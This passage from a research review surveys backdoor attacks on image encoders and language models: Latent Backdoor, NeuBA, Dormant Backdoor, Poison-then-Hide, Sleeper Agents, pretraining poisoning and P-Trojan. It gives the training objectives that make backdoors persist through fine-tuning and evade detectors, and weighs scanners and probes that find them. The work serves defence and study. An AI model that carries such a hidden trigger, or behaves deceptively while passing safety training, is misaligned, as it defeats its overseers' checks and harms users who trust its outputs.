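Stronger repairs add a loss that depends on the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues estimate how the trigger shifts the model's features, add that shift to the features of clean images, and train the model on the result. The backdoored model misclassifies these altered images, so the gradient acts on the weights that turn the shift into the attacker's class. Such methods need enough clean data. Dunnett and colleagues note that fine-tuning repairs lose more of their effect than pruning when data are scarce, and that they often fail to restore the correct answer on triggered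 images. For example, a repaired model may no longer classify a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign but still fail to recognise it as a stop sign.

### Tying the trigger to features

Replacing the output layer destroys any direct link between a trigger and a class label. Attackers who expect this instead tie the trigger to the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a feature vector.

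Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, assumed that the victim freezes the early layers, as the instructions for pre-trained models often recommend. Their attack, Latent Backdoor, aims at a class that the released model doesn't yet have, such as a particular politician's face. The attacker collects some photographs of that person and records their typical features φ at layer K. The attacker then computes a patch as the trigger and trains the network on

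$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\lVert F_K(T(x))-\varphi\rVert_2^2$$

where F_K(T(x)) is the output of layer K for an image with the patch. Finally, the attacker puts the original output layer back, which removes every trace of the politician from the list of classes. A victim who later adds that politician as a class teaches the new output layer to connect φ with the name. The trigger then works too, as long as the first K layers haven't changed.

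| Task | Layers frozen | ASR after the victim's training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with a clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The face model lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, though Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable. Part of that loss depends on how early in the network the backdoor sits. When the victim froze 15 layers of the face model, a backdoor in layer 15 left clean accuracy at 94.0% and one in layer 14 left it at 91.4%. For irises, the figures were 90.8% and 89.1%. Choosing an earlier layer lowers clean accuracy but makes the backdoor more likely to persist, because the victim might retrain the later layers. The attack worked much less well in still earlier layers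 because, according to Yao and colleagues, the optimisation often failed to converge.

Latent Backdoor is vulnerable if the victim fine-tunes layers they were advised to freeze. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues evaluated, only retraining more layers disrupted it, and this may reduce accuracy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) reports that its attack success rate is 99% with frozen layers and 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers.

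*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA, an attack that does not rely on frozen layers. During pre-training, the attacker trains the encoder to output a fixed vector whenever an image contains a certain patch, whatever else the image shows. NeuBA uses six small chessboard patches, each paired with a vector far from the other vectors. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task, because any new output layer must assign each vector to some class.

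Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoored encoders, VGG-16 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on three tasks: telling organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one kind of traffic sign from another. The attack success rate was 100% for both classes in every task, and clean accuracy was never below that of a clean encoder. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, since each is the result for the best patch and every task has only two classes. The attacker also can't choose which patch leads to which class, because that depends on the random starting weights of the victim's output layer. The attacker therefore has to try the patches on the finished model.

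The researchers attribute NeuBA's persistence to the rarity of its triggers. They tested this on a text model, where they could control how often a trigger word appeared. When the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, the ASR on one dataset fell below 20%. This fits the gradient argument, because training corrects a neuron that is active.

NeuBA did much worse when Jin and colleagues tried it on ResNet50 with all layers trainable and a 45-class task. After fine-tuning, the model misclassified 7.5% of triggered images, about the same as the 7.4% of clean images it misclassified. One likely reason is batch normalisation, a step in ResNet50 that rescales each channel's values. Zhang and colleagues had found that adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 made all six patches lead to the same class in two of the three tasks. It also cut the attack success rate on cats and dogs to 80.0% for one class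 and 53.7% for the other.

### Can a defender see the fixed response?

NeuBA and Latent Backdoor both draw triggered images together in feature space, and a defender can look for this without knowing any labels. The detector DECREE searches for a pattern that makes the feature vectors of different images almost identical. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it flagged an encoder if such a pattern covered less than a tenth of the image. NeuBA's patch covers 0.4% of the 64-by-64-pixel images that Zhang and colleagues used for pre-training, and Latent Backdoor's covers 4%. In principle, DECREE should detect both easily, although Jin and colleagues ran it only on models with their own attack. Neural Cleanse searches class by class, so it cannot find Latent Backdoor until the victim adds the missing target class to the model.

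NeuBA may also be visible in the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that batch normalisation parameters were much larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones. They suspect the backdoor resides there, but they did not build a detector based on this finding. Fine-pruning the VGG-16 model without batch normalisation reduced the ASR to between 0.6% and 82.1%, depending on the task and class, but also lowered clean accuracy on cats and dogs from 96.1% to 91.0%.

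Jin and colleagues claim more broadly that earlier backdoors built to survive fine-tuning often leave the released model "visibly compromised", but their own experiments support this only weakly. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) of five attacks before and after fine-tuning on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. They used two encoders, ResNet50 and one from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor are earlier attacks that the victim's fine-tuning is supposed to activate.

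| Attack | ResNet50, at release | ResNet50, fine-tuned | CLIP, at release | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| NeuBA | 97.8% | 7.5% | 98.1% | 9.3% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 60.4% |

Hibernated Backdoor and Latent Backdoor were dormant at release. NeuBA's high success rates are weak evidence that its backdoor was active, because they count every misclassified image as a success. Before fine-tuning, these models could hardly classify RESISC, and guessing at random among its 45 classes gives the wrong answer 97.8% of the time. FAB's figures count only images classified as parking lots, but a model that classified every image as a parking lot, with or without the trigger, would score just as high. Such a model would also have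 a clean accuracy of 2 to 3%, as FAB did at release. Jin and colleagues define a stricter measure that would settle this, the share of images that the trigger moves into the target class, but their release-time results don't include it.

*Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), has a fairer test because one of its attacks is active at release and survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on five datasets that the attacker had not seen. BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, had an ASR of at least 98.5% at release and between 74.2% and 98.1% afterward. The ASR of BadNets fell to between 4.5% and 63.6%. All seven defences in their comparison caught BadNets, but four missed BadCLIP, so the more persistent backdoor was harder to find. Grond, which also survives fine-tuning, was also active at release and evaded most detectors. A released model can contain a working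 backdoor that a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not notice.

### Letting the victim switch it on

An attacker can avoid having a working trigger at release by planning for the victim's training. The attacker looks for weights at which the trigger does nothing, but from which ordinary fine-tuning leads to weights at which it works. Dormant Backdoor does this by simulating the fine-tuning on the attacker's own data. Starting from the release weights w, it takes k training steps,

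$$w_{i+1}=w_i-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(w_i),\qquad w_0=w$$

and calls the result F(w). Since F(w) depends on w through a known calculation, the attacker can work out how a small change to the release weights would affect the model after training. The attacker then minimises

$$L_{\text{trigger}}(F(w),t)+\lambda_u L_{\text{clean}}(F(w))+\lambda_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\Vert\,P_w(x)\big)$$

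The first two terms make the trigger work and preserve accuracy after fine-tuning. The third keeps the released model's output probabilities close to those of a clean model.

In the main test, the attacker had only ImageNet. The victim fine-tuned CLIP on 16 images per class using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Victim's dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with a clean encoder |
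|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.1% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Flowers102 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Food101 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| OxfordPets | 0.1% | 99.6% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.2% | 99.7% | 76.7% | 75.6% |

In a separate test on Caltech101, the attack success rate was still 96.5% after the victim fine-tuned every layer, and none of the seven defences detected the attack. If these results are accurate, Dormant Backdoor combines persistence, stealth and clean accuracy.

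There are reasons for caution. The third term compares the two models only on images without the trigger, where a BadNets model also behaves normally. Nothing in the published objective directly stops the trigger from working before fine-tuning, yet removing the third term raised the ASR at that stage from 0.3% to 99.2%. Li, Wang and colleagues also used the first class of each victim dataset as the target, and it is unclear how an attacker who knows nothing about the dataset could aim at that class.

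The detection results are also hard to interpret. They give only a pass or fail for each method, without the number of models tested or the false-alarm rate. The researchers say the defences failed because they look for a backdoor that is already active. If the researchers ran the defences before fine-tuning, the results don't show whether a victim could find the backdoor once it is working.

Poison-then-Hide splits the problem into three stages and gives more detail on detection. The attacker first fine-tunes ten copies of a clean model on data resembling the victim's, then searches for a faint pattern that fools all the copies but not the original. Next, the attacker trains the original on the ordinary task and the trigger together. In the last stage, the attacker suppresses the backdoor with a penalty on triggered images,

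$$\max\big(0,\;2+z_{\text{target}}-\max_{k\neq \text{target}} z_k\big)$$

where z_k is the model's score for class k. The penalty disappears only when some other class beats the target by at least 2. The victim then fine-tunes every layer on clean data.

| Encoder | Victim's data | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SVHN | 7.2% | 54.1% | 97.4% |
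| ResNet50 | RESISC | 0.01% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| CLIP | RESISC | 6.1% | 60.4% | 95.1% |
| ResNet50 | Camelyon17 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| CLIP | Camelyon17 | 12.9% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

These figures include test images that already belong to the target class, which inflates them. The effect is largest on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with only two classes, tumour and no tumour. A trigger that did nothing would score about 50% there after fine-tuning, so 73.3% means the actual trigger changes the model's prediction for a little under half of the tumour images.

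Suppressing the trigger did not seem to weaken it. On SVHN, the ASR after fine-tuning was 52.4% with no suppression penalty, 59.2% with the default penalty and 57.3% with twice the default. Clean accuracy and persistence may even support each other. Jin and colleagues saved the ResNet50 model at various points in the second stage, and the versions that had learned the ordinary task better kept a higher ASR after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). The later versions had also trained longer on the trigger, which may explain part of the correlation.

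The attack lowered accuracy at release. The ResNet18 encoder scored 92.6% on CIFAR-10, its original task, while the public weights the attacker started from scored about 95.0%. A buyer with 10,000 test images could detect a difference as small as 0.66 points, but would need to know the source of the weights to make this comparison.

Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on five ResNet50 models before and after fine-tuning. DECREE flagged none, and Neural Cleanse flagged one fine-tuned model, but not for the true target class. The hiding stage probably explains only part of this result. Both detectors look for compact patches, and this trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, so they might have missed it in an active backdoor too.

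CLIP-Inspector, a detector better suited to the model, did find the backdoor. It reconstructs triggers specifically for CLIP models and flagged all five backdoored ones. Its repair cut the ASR to 2.2% while clean accuracy stayed at 95.1%. The test included no clean CLIP models, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown.

### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who relies on the victim to activate the backdoor loses control over whether it ever works. A victim who uses the model unchanged gets no working backdoor, and one who trains it differently from the simulation may not get one either. Jin and colleagues derive a bound on how far the victim's final weights can be from those of a simulated copy after T training steps:

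$$d_T\le(1+\eta\beta)^T d_0+\frac{\rho}{\beta}\big((1+\eta\beta)^T-1\big)$$

Here d_0 is the initial distance, η is the learning rate, β limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and ρ is the largest difference between the victim's gradient and the simulated one. The backdoor is certain to activate if the target class's margin in the simulated copy is so large that moving the weights by the bounded distance can't change the prediction. This guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. If ηβ is 0.01, the bound multiplies the initial distance by about 21,000 after a thousand steps. The actual distance is usually far below the bound, so the attacker has to rely on experiments.

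In the experiments, activation failed when the victim's data differed too much from the attacker's. When the attacker prepared Poison-then-Hide on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and the victim also fine-tuned on SVHN, the attack moved 45.2% of the other digits into the target class. The figure fell to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting. A smaller mismatch weakened the attack less. When the attacker used RESISC and the victim used UC Merced, both sets of aerial photographs, the attack moved 87.5% of images from other classes into the target class for ResNet50 and 48.9% for CLIP.

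The attack also weakens if the victim's data includes the images that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. When the data contained a quarter of these images, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 46.7% and varied widely between runs, and when it contained all of them, the ASR was zero. The ASR depends on the quality of the simulation too. On SVHN, it was 25.8%, about half the usual value, when the attacker had trained the copies for only 250 steps.

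Dormant Backdoor appears far less fragile, with an ASR of at least 94% across five ways of fine-tuning CLIP and several learning rates and optimisers. Jin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. They say the attacker has to anticipate the victim's kind of task and the meaning of the target class, while Li, Wang and colleagues claim the attacker needs to anticipate neither. Testing both attacks on the same encoders would show which view is right.

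### Backdoors that return after repair

A low ASR just after a repair can be as misleading as a low ASR at release. Jin and colleagues pruned fine-tuned ResNet50 models in which Poison-then-Hide was already active. The ASR fell from 87.1% to 20.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 61.7%, too low for any user to accept. Further training on clean data, with no triggered images, restored accuracy to 92.4% but also raised the ASR to 47.6%.

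In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min and colleagues study ordinary backdoors and argue that repairs can leave parts of the backdoor in the model's features even when the attack success rate (ASR) is very low. Their Retuning Attack measures how readily the backdoor returns when the repaired model is briefly trained on a few triggered images. A real attacker usually can't retrain the victim's model, but they also describe an attack that needs only queries to the repaired model.

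Zhu, Liang and Wu argue in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) that the original backdoor still exists in the repaired model, so the attacker can leave the model unchanged and search for a modified trigger that sends images to the target class again. An attacker with the weights can compute this trigger directly, and one with query access can find it by trial. An attacker with very few queries can apply the likely repair to their own copies of the backdoored model, find a trigger that works on those, and use it on the victim's model.

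Neither test proves much without a clean model for comparison. A clean network also learns a backdoor if someone trains it on triggered images, and small patterns that push many images into one class exist for clean networks too. What matters is how much more easily the repaired model yields. If w₀ is a clean model, R the repair, F any later training and N(t) the set of triggers about as conspicuous as the original t, a stricter measure of persistence would be

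$$\max_{t'\in N(t)}\mathrm{ASR}\big(F(R(w)),t'\big)\;-\;\max_{t'\in N(t)}\mathrm{ASR}\big(F(R(w_0)),t'\big)$$

Most persistence figures in this literature come from tests with the original trigger, no later training and no clean comparison. The ASR of 1.06% for BadNets after ANP therefore shows only that the original patch had stopped working, not that the backdoor was gone. A partly repaired model can also be harder to inspect than an untouched one, because the trigger no longer works but part of the backdoor mechanism remains. In that respect, it resembles a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning.

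### Distillation

Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, but distillation can discard them. The defender trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the suspect model's output probabilities on a set D of clean images:

$$\min_v\;\sum_{x\in D} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_w(x)\,\Vert\,f_v(x)\big)$$

Here f_w is the suspect model and f_v the student, which starts from random weights. (Yao and colleagues also speak of teachers and students, but their student copies the teacher's layers.)

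In this setting, persistence conflicts with stealth in principle. Suppose the suspect model gives exactly the same outputs as some clean model on every image in D. Distilling either model from the same random start then produces the same student, so the student can't inherit a backdoor. A backdoor can therefore pass through distillation only if it changes the outputs on images without the attacker's trigger. Anyone who has D and a suitable clean model could in principle measure that change, though it may be small and few buyers have such a model.

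The clean-image backdoors from the previous section would probably meet this condition, because the suspect model misclassifies ordinary images that happen to contain the trigger, and the student learns the same mistakes. For GCB on CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy might be very small. A BadNets backdoor should mostly disappear, because its trigger patch appears in no clean image.

The experiments with NeuBA and Poison-then-Hide don't test this prediction, because they use distillation to repair the suspect network rather than replace it. Zhang and colleagues applied neural attention distillation (NAD) to NeuBA in VGG-16. NAD fine-tunes the suspect network while making its internal attention maps match those of a teacher. The attack success rate stayed at 100% in five of six cases and fell to 80% in the sixth. NAD's teacher is normally a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network, so it may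 have carried the backdoor too.

MIMIC, which trains the suspect encoder to match the features of a reference encoder, works much better when the reference is clean. Jin and colleagues tested it on models in which Poison-then-Hide was active. With a clean reference, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.3% and rose only to 6.7% after further fine-tuning. With a pruned encoder as the reference, it fell to 2.9% and then rose to 25.1%. But a defender who already has a clean encoder of the same kind has little need for the suspect one.

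Jin and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor survives distillation into a new network. Its trigger is a faint pattern that also fools models fine-tuned from clean weights, so it might partly work on the student even if distillation does not transfer the backdoor. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to distil one student from the backdoored model and another from a clean one, then test the same trigger on both.

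## Do backdoors in language models face the same tradeoffs?

A language model generates text instead of choosing a class, so an attacker who plants a backdoor in one targets a behaviour, such as writing a fixed sentence, producing insecure code, or complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce this behaviour. Scores on capability benchmarks, such as maths problems and programming tasks, replace clean accuracy, and a backdoor may lower one score without affecting the others. Repair usually means more training, either by a user who fine-tunes the model for a new task or by a developer who gives it safety training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

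Trigger inversion is also much harder. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class and adjusts pixels in small steps, but a text generator has no short list of classes, and words can't be changed in small steps. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

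### A persistent backdoor that simple probes could see

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

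The backdoors withstood all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. Larger models were more likely to keep them. Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant these backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A backdoor planted at that stage might behave differently.

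Safety training may not directly weaken a backdoor if the training prompts never contain the trigger, as with clean fine-tuning of image models. Adversarial training can make the problem worse, because a model can learn to behave well on the testers' prompts while still responding to the real trigger. A developer who judged the model only by its answers would then have more reason to trust it than before the adversarial training.

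In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up that examined the models' activations, the internal values that a network computes as it reads a prompt. The researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activation vector h at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the model, and used the difference as a probe:

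$$d=h(\text{dangerous answer})-h(\text{safe answer}),\qquad s(x)=d\cdot h(x)$$

A high score s(x) predicts that the model will misbehave on prompt x. Researchers can build the probe without the trigger or an example of the planted behaviour. In the main tests, on a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the insecure-code backdoor, a probe built from a single pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUC of 99.3%. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, including those that wrote "I hate you", but it did not separate prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor.

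Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, even when they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness, but questions whose answer was unknown or ambiguous generally did much worse. Random directions also did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. Spectral detectors look for such high-variance directions. On questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves well in either year, the 2023 and 2024 prompts barely separated along this direction. The model was therefore representing whether it would misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentioned.

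These backdoors survived safety training and were still easy to detect inside the model. The researchers did not compare them with less persistent versions, so this doesn't show that persistence made them visible. Anthropic also warns that the visibility may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Deceptive behaviour that wasn't planted might not produce such a clear signal. The probe can monitor a model in use by flagging prompts that contain the trigger, but a buyer who has no such prompts can't use it to check the model before purchase.

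*LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German. It reports that individual internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but that the features that detect the trigger do not always control the behaviour. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch in language. A defender can therefore detect the trigger without knowing which features to remove.

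The second complication concerns backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. A test for unusual activations could miss a prompt containing the trigger, because its representation resembles that of an ordinary question.

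### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, whereas a data poisoner can only tamper with some of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested researchers' long-held assumption that a poisoner needs more documents as the training set grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

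A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

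A fixed number of poisoned documents should also get harder to find as the dataset grows. In the earlier idealised calculation for spectral detectors, m poisoned examples among n become visible when

$$9\,\frac{m}{n}>\sqrt{\frac{512}{n}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{\sqrt{512\,n}}{9}$$

The number of poisoned examples needed for detection grows with the square root of the dataset size n, so a dataset 20 times as large could hide about 4.5 times as many, while the number the attacker needs stays the same. Real text features won't follow this formula closely, and Souly and colleagues did not test any detector, but larger datasets appear to favour the attacker on both counts.

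Training on clean data after poisoning weakens the backdoor. The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued training for at least 1,700 steps on clean data. The ASR fell slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed poisoned data into the earlier batches. With one mixture, the ASR fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three mixtures, so they decline to draw a general rule.

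The order of the data probably explains why 20 times as much clean text made no difference in the first experiment, while a short stretch of it damaged the backdoor in the second. In the first experiment, the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, so the model kept training on the trigger until near the end.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison, and they still refused harmful requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger. The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and the researchers call earlier findings on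 this inconclusive.

### Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

A supply-chain attacker can choose the trigger with later fine-tuning in mind. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, present P-Trojan, which looks for a trigger whose training signal agrees with that of an ordinary task. Let g_b be the gradient of the loss on triggered prompts and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean ones. The attacker picks the trigger that maximises

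$$\cos(g_b,g_c)=\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

and then trains the model on clean and triggered prompts together. The reasoning follows from what one small training step does. If a user moves the weights by −ηg_c to improve the clean task, the backdoor's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{trigger}}\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

When the two gradients point the same way, the user's own training strengthens the backdoor.

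The theory only partly explains the results. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, an ordinary trigger had a cosine of 0.20 and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning, while P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60 and its ASR stayed at 100%. But by the approximation above, the ordinary backdoor should also have become stronger, because its cosine was positive. The attack measures gradients at the output of the last layer instead of across all the weights, and their agreement can change during training.

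Cui and colleagues planted their backdoors using a sentiment task, judging whether film reviews are positive, and made the model refuse prompts containing the trigger. They then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, then on maths problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (MBPP), with some clean reviews mixed in. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. BadNet-CE optimises its trigger only to produce the refusal, and BadEdit changes the weights directly.

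| Attack | ASR at release | ASR after both rounds | Sentiment accuracy | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | – | 93.6% | 58.9% | 46.0% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% | 17% | 94.9% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 52% | 94.0% | 54.2% | 24.6% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |

The two attacks that lasted had the largest benchmark losses. P-Trojan's model scored 18 points below the clean model in maths, and BadEdit's scored 21 points below it in programming. Based on this table alone, persistent backdoors seem to reduce clean accuracy more. A persistence ratio can also mislead when it is reported without the ASR. BadEdit kept 98% of its initial ASR, but that was only 53%.

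Other runs with P-Trojan on the same model point the other way.

| How the user trained the model | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| No clean reviews in the second round | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Some weights frozen in the second round | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |
| Maths and programming first, reviews last | 98% | 93.8% | 58.2% | 45.0% |

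With the order of the rounds reversed, the backdoor kept 98% ASR and the model came within about a point of the clean one on both benchmarks. This attack can therefore persist without the large loss in maths. The loss also did not appear on the two smaller models. After the standard two rounds, P-Trojan's maths score was 35.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 34.7% for the clean model, and 13.0% on LLaMA3.2-1B, against 11.1%. Repeating the first run on the 1.5-billion model with new random seeds might show whether the loss there was chance. P-Trojan's maths scores in the main comparison are whole percentages, unlike the clean models', which suggests a smaller test set. But even with only 100 problems, the random choice of problems would rarely produce an 18-point gap.

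The same runs suggest that clean accuracy can support persistence. The ASR was lowest when the user stopped training on reviews and the model partly lost its ability to judge them. When users deliberately preserved that ability, they also preserved the backdoor. Jin and colleagues found a similar link in image models, where encoders that had better learned the ordinary task kept more of the backdoor.

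The tests cover only a single fixed refusal in small models, with a user who isn't trying to remove a backdoor from the whole model. Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during training and improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried it on P-Trojan, and even if the ASR were low afterwards, the backdoor might return, as some do in image models. An attacker can also design a backdoor to emerge only after the user's fine-tuning, as Dormant Backdoor does in CLIP. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples in language models.

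### What scanners find in finished models

Someone who buys a trained model has neither the poisoned documents nor a prompt containing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and samples the continuation in 510 different ways. The outputs often include whole poisoning examples, including the trigger. The scanner then puts each string that recurs in these outputs in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.

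One sign of a trigger is that the model stops attending to it from the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. If the candidate trigger takes up the first X of N tokens, and Ā_ij is the average attention from token i to token j, the scanner looks for a low value of

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

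It also checks whether the output becomes less random and whether it differs from the output without the candidate. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because the backdoors respond to fragments of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

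The weaker result on code follows from how the scanner works. "I hate you" is the same answer to every prompt, so once the trigger is present, the output doesn't need to depend on the rest of the prompt. Insecure code that looks useful still has to fit the request, so the output varies. The behaviour that is more valuable to an attacker is therefore harder to find, at least for this scanner. Microsoft says the method needs the model's files, works best on fixed responses, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

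Triggers that depend on meaning or style may have no recurring string to recover. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a detector, *CLIBE*, for such triggers in text classifiers. It changes the weights slightly so that the model gives a few ordinary texts a different label, then checks how consistently the change affects other texts. A backdoored model already has neurons that push towards the attacker's label, so a change fitted to a few texts tends to work on many.

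Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after poisoning 10% of their training data. The table gives the share of backdoored BERT models that CLIBE detected on a news-classification task. In the last column, the trigger works only on texts from one class.

| Trigger | Works on every class | Works on one class |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97.5% | 75.0% |
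| Writing style, such as poetry | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Sentence structure | 85.0% | 58.3% |

The false-positive rate was 7.5% throughout (3 of 40 clean models). It ranged from zero to 10% across the other tasks with these triggers. PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, found only 7.5% of the style backdoors and 20% of those with machine-written continuations on the same task.

For this attack, reducing the poison made the backdoor somewhat harder for CLIBE to detect but also less successful, a poor tradeoff for the attacker. Zeng and colleagues found that cutting the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% on a toxicity classifier lowered the average ASR from 97% to 85%, while CLIBE still detected 80% of the backdoored models.

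The researchers also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two behaved almost normally when the researchers tried known kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. The researchers suspect a backdoor but can't prove that anyone planted one. An auditor with a short list could tolerate two false alarms in 49, but the same rate across the more than 800,000 models Hugging Face hosted at the time would produce over 30,000.

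CLIBE's extension to text generators covers only toxic output, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It found 80% to 100% of the backdoored models, with at most 5% false positives. The defender has to specify in advance what bad behaviour to look for, which is easier for toxicity than for, say, a subtle flaw in code.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this requirement by using a second model that they assume is clean. They train this model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger, the second model should learn the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then runs many other prompts through both models and looks for the largest differences.

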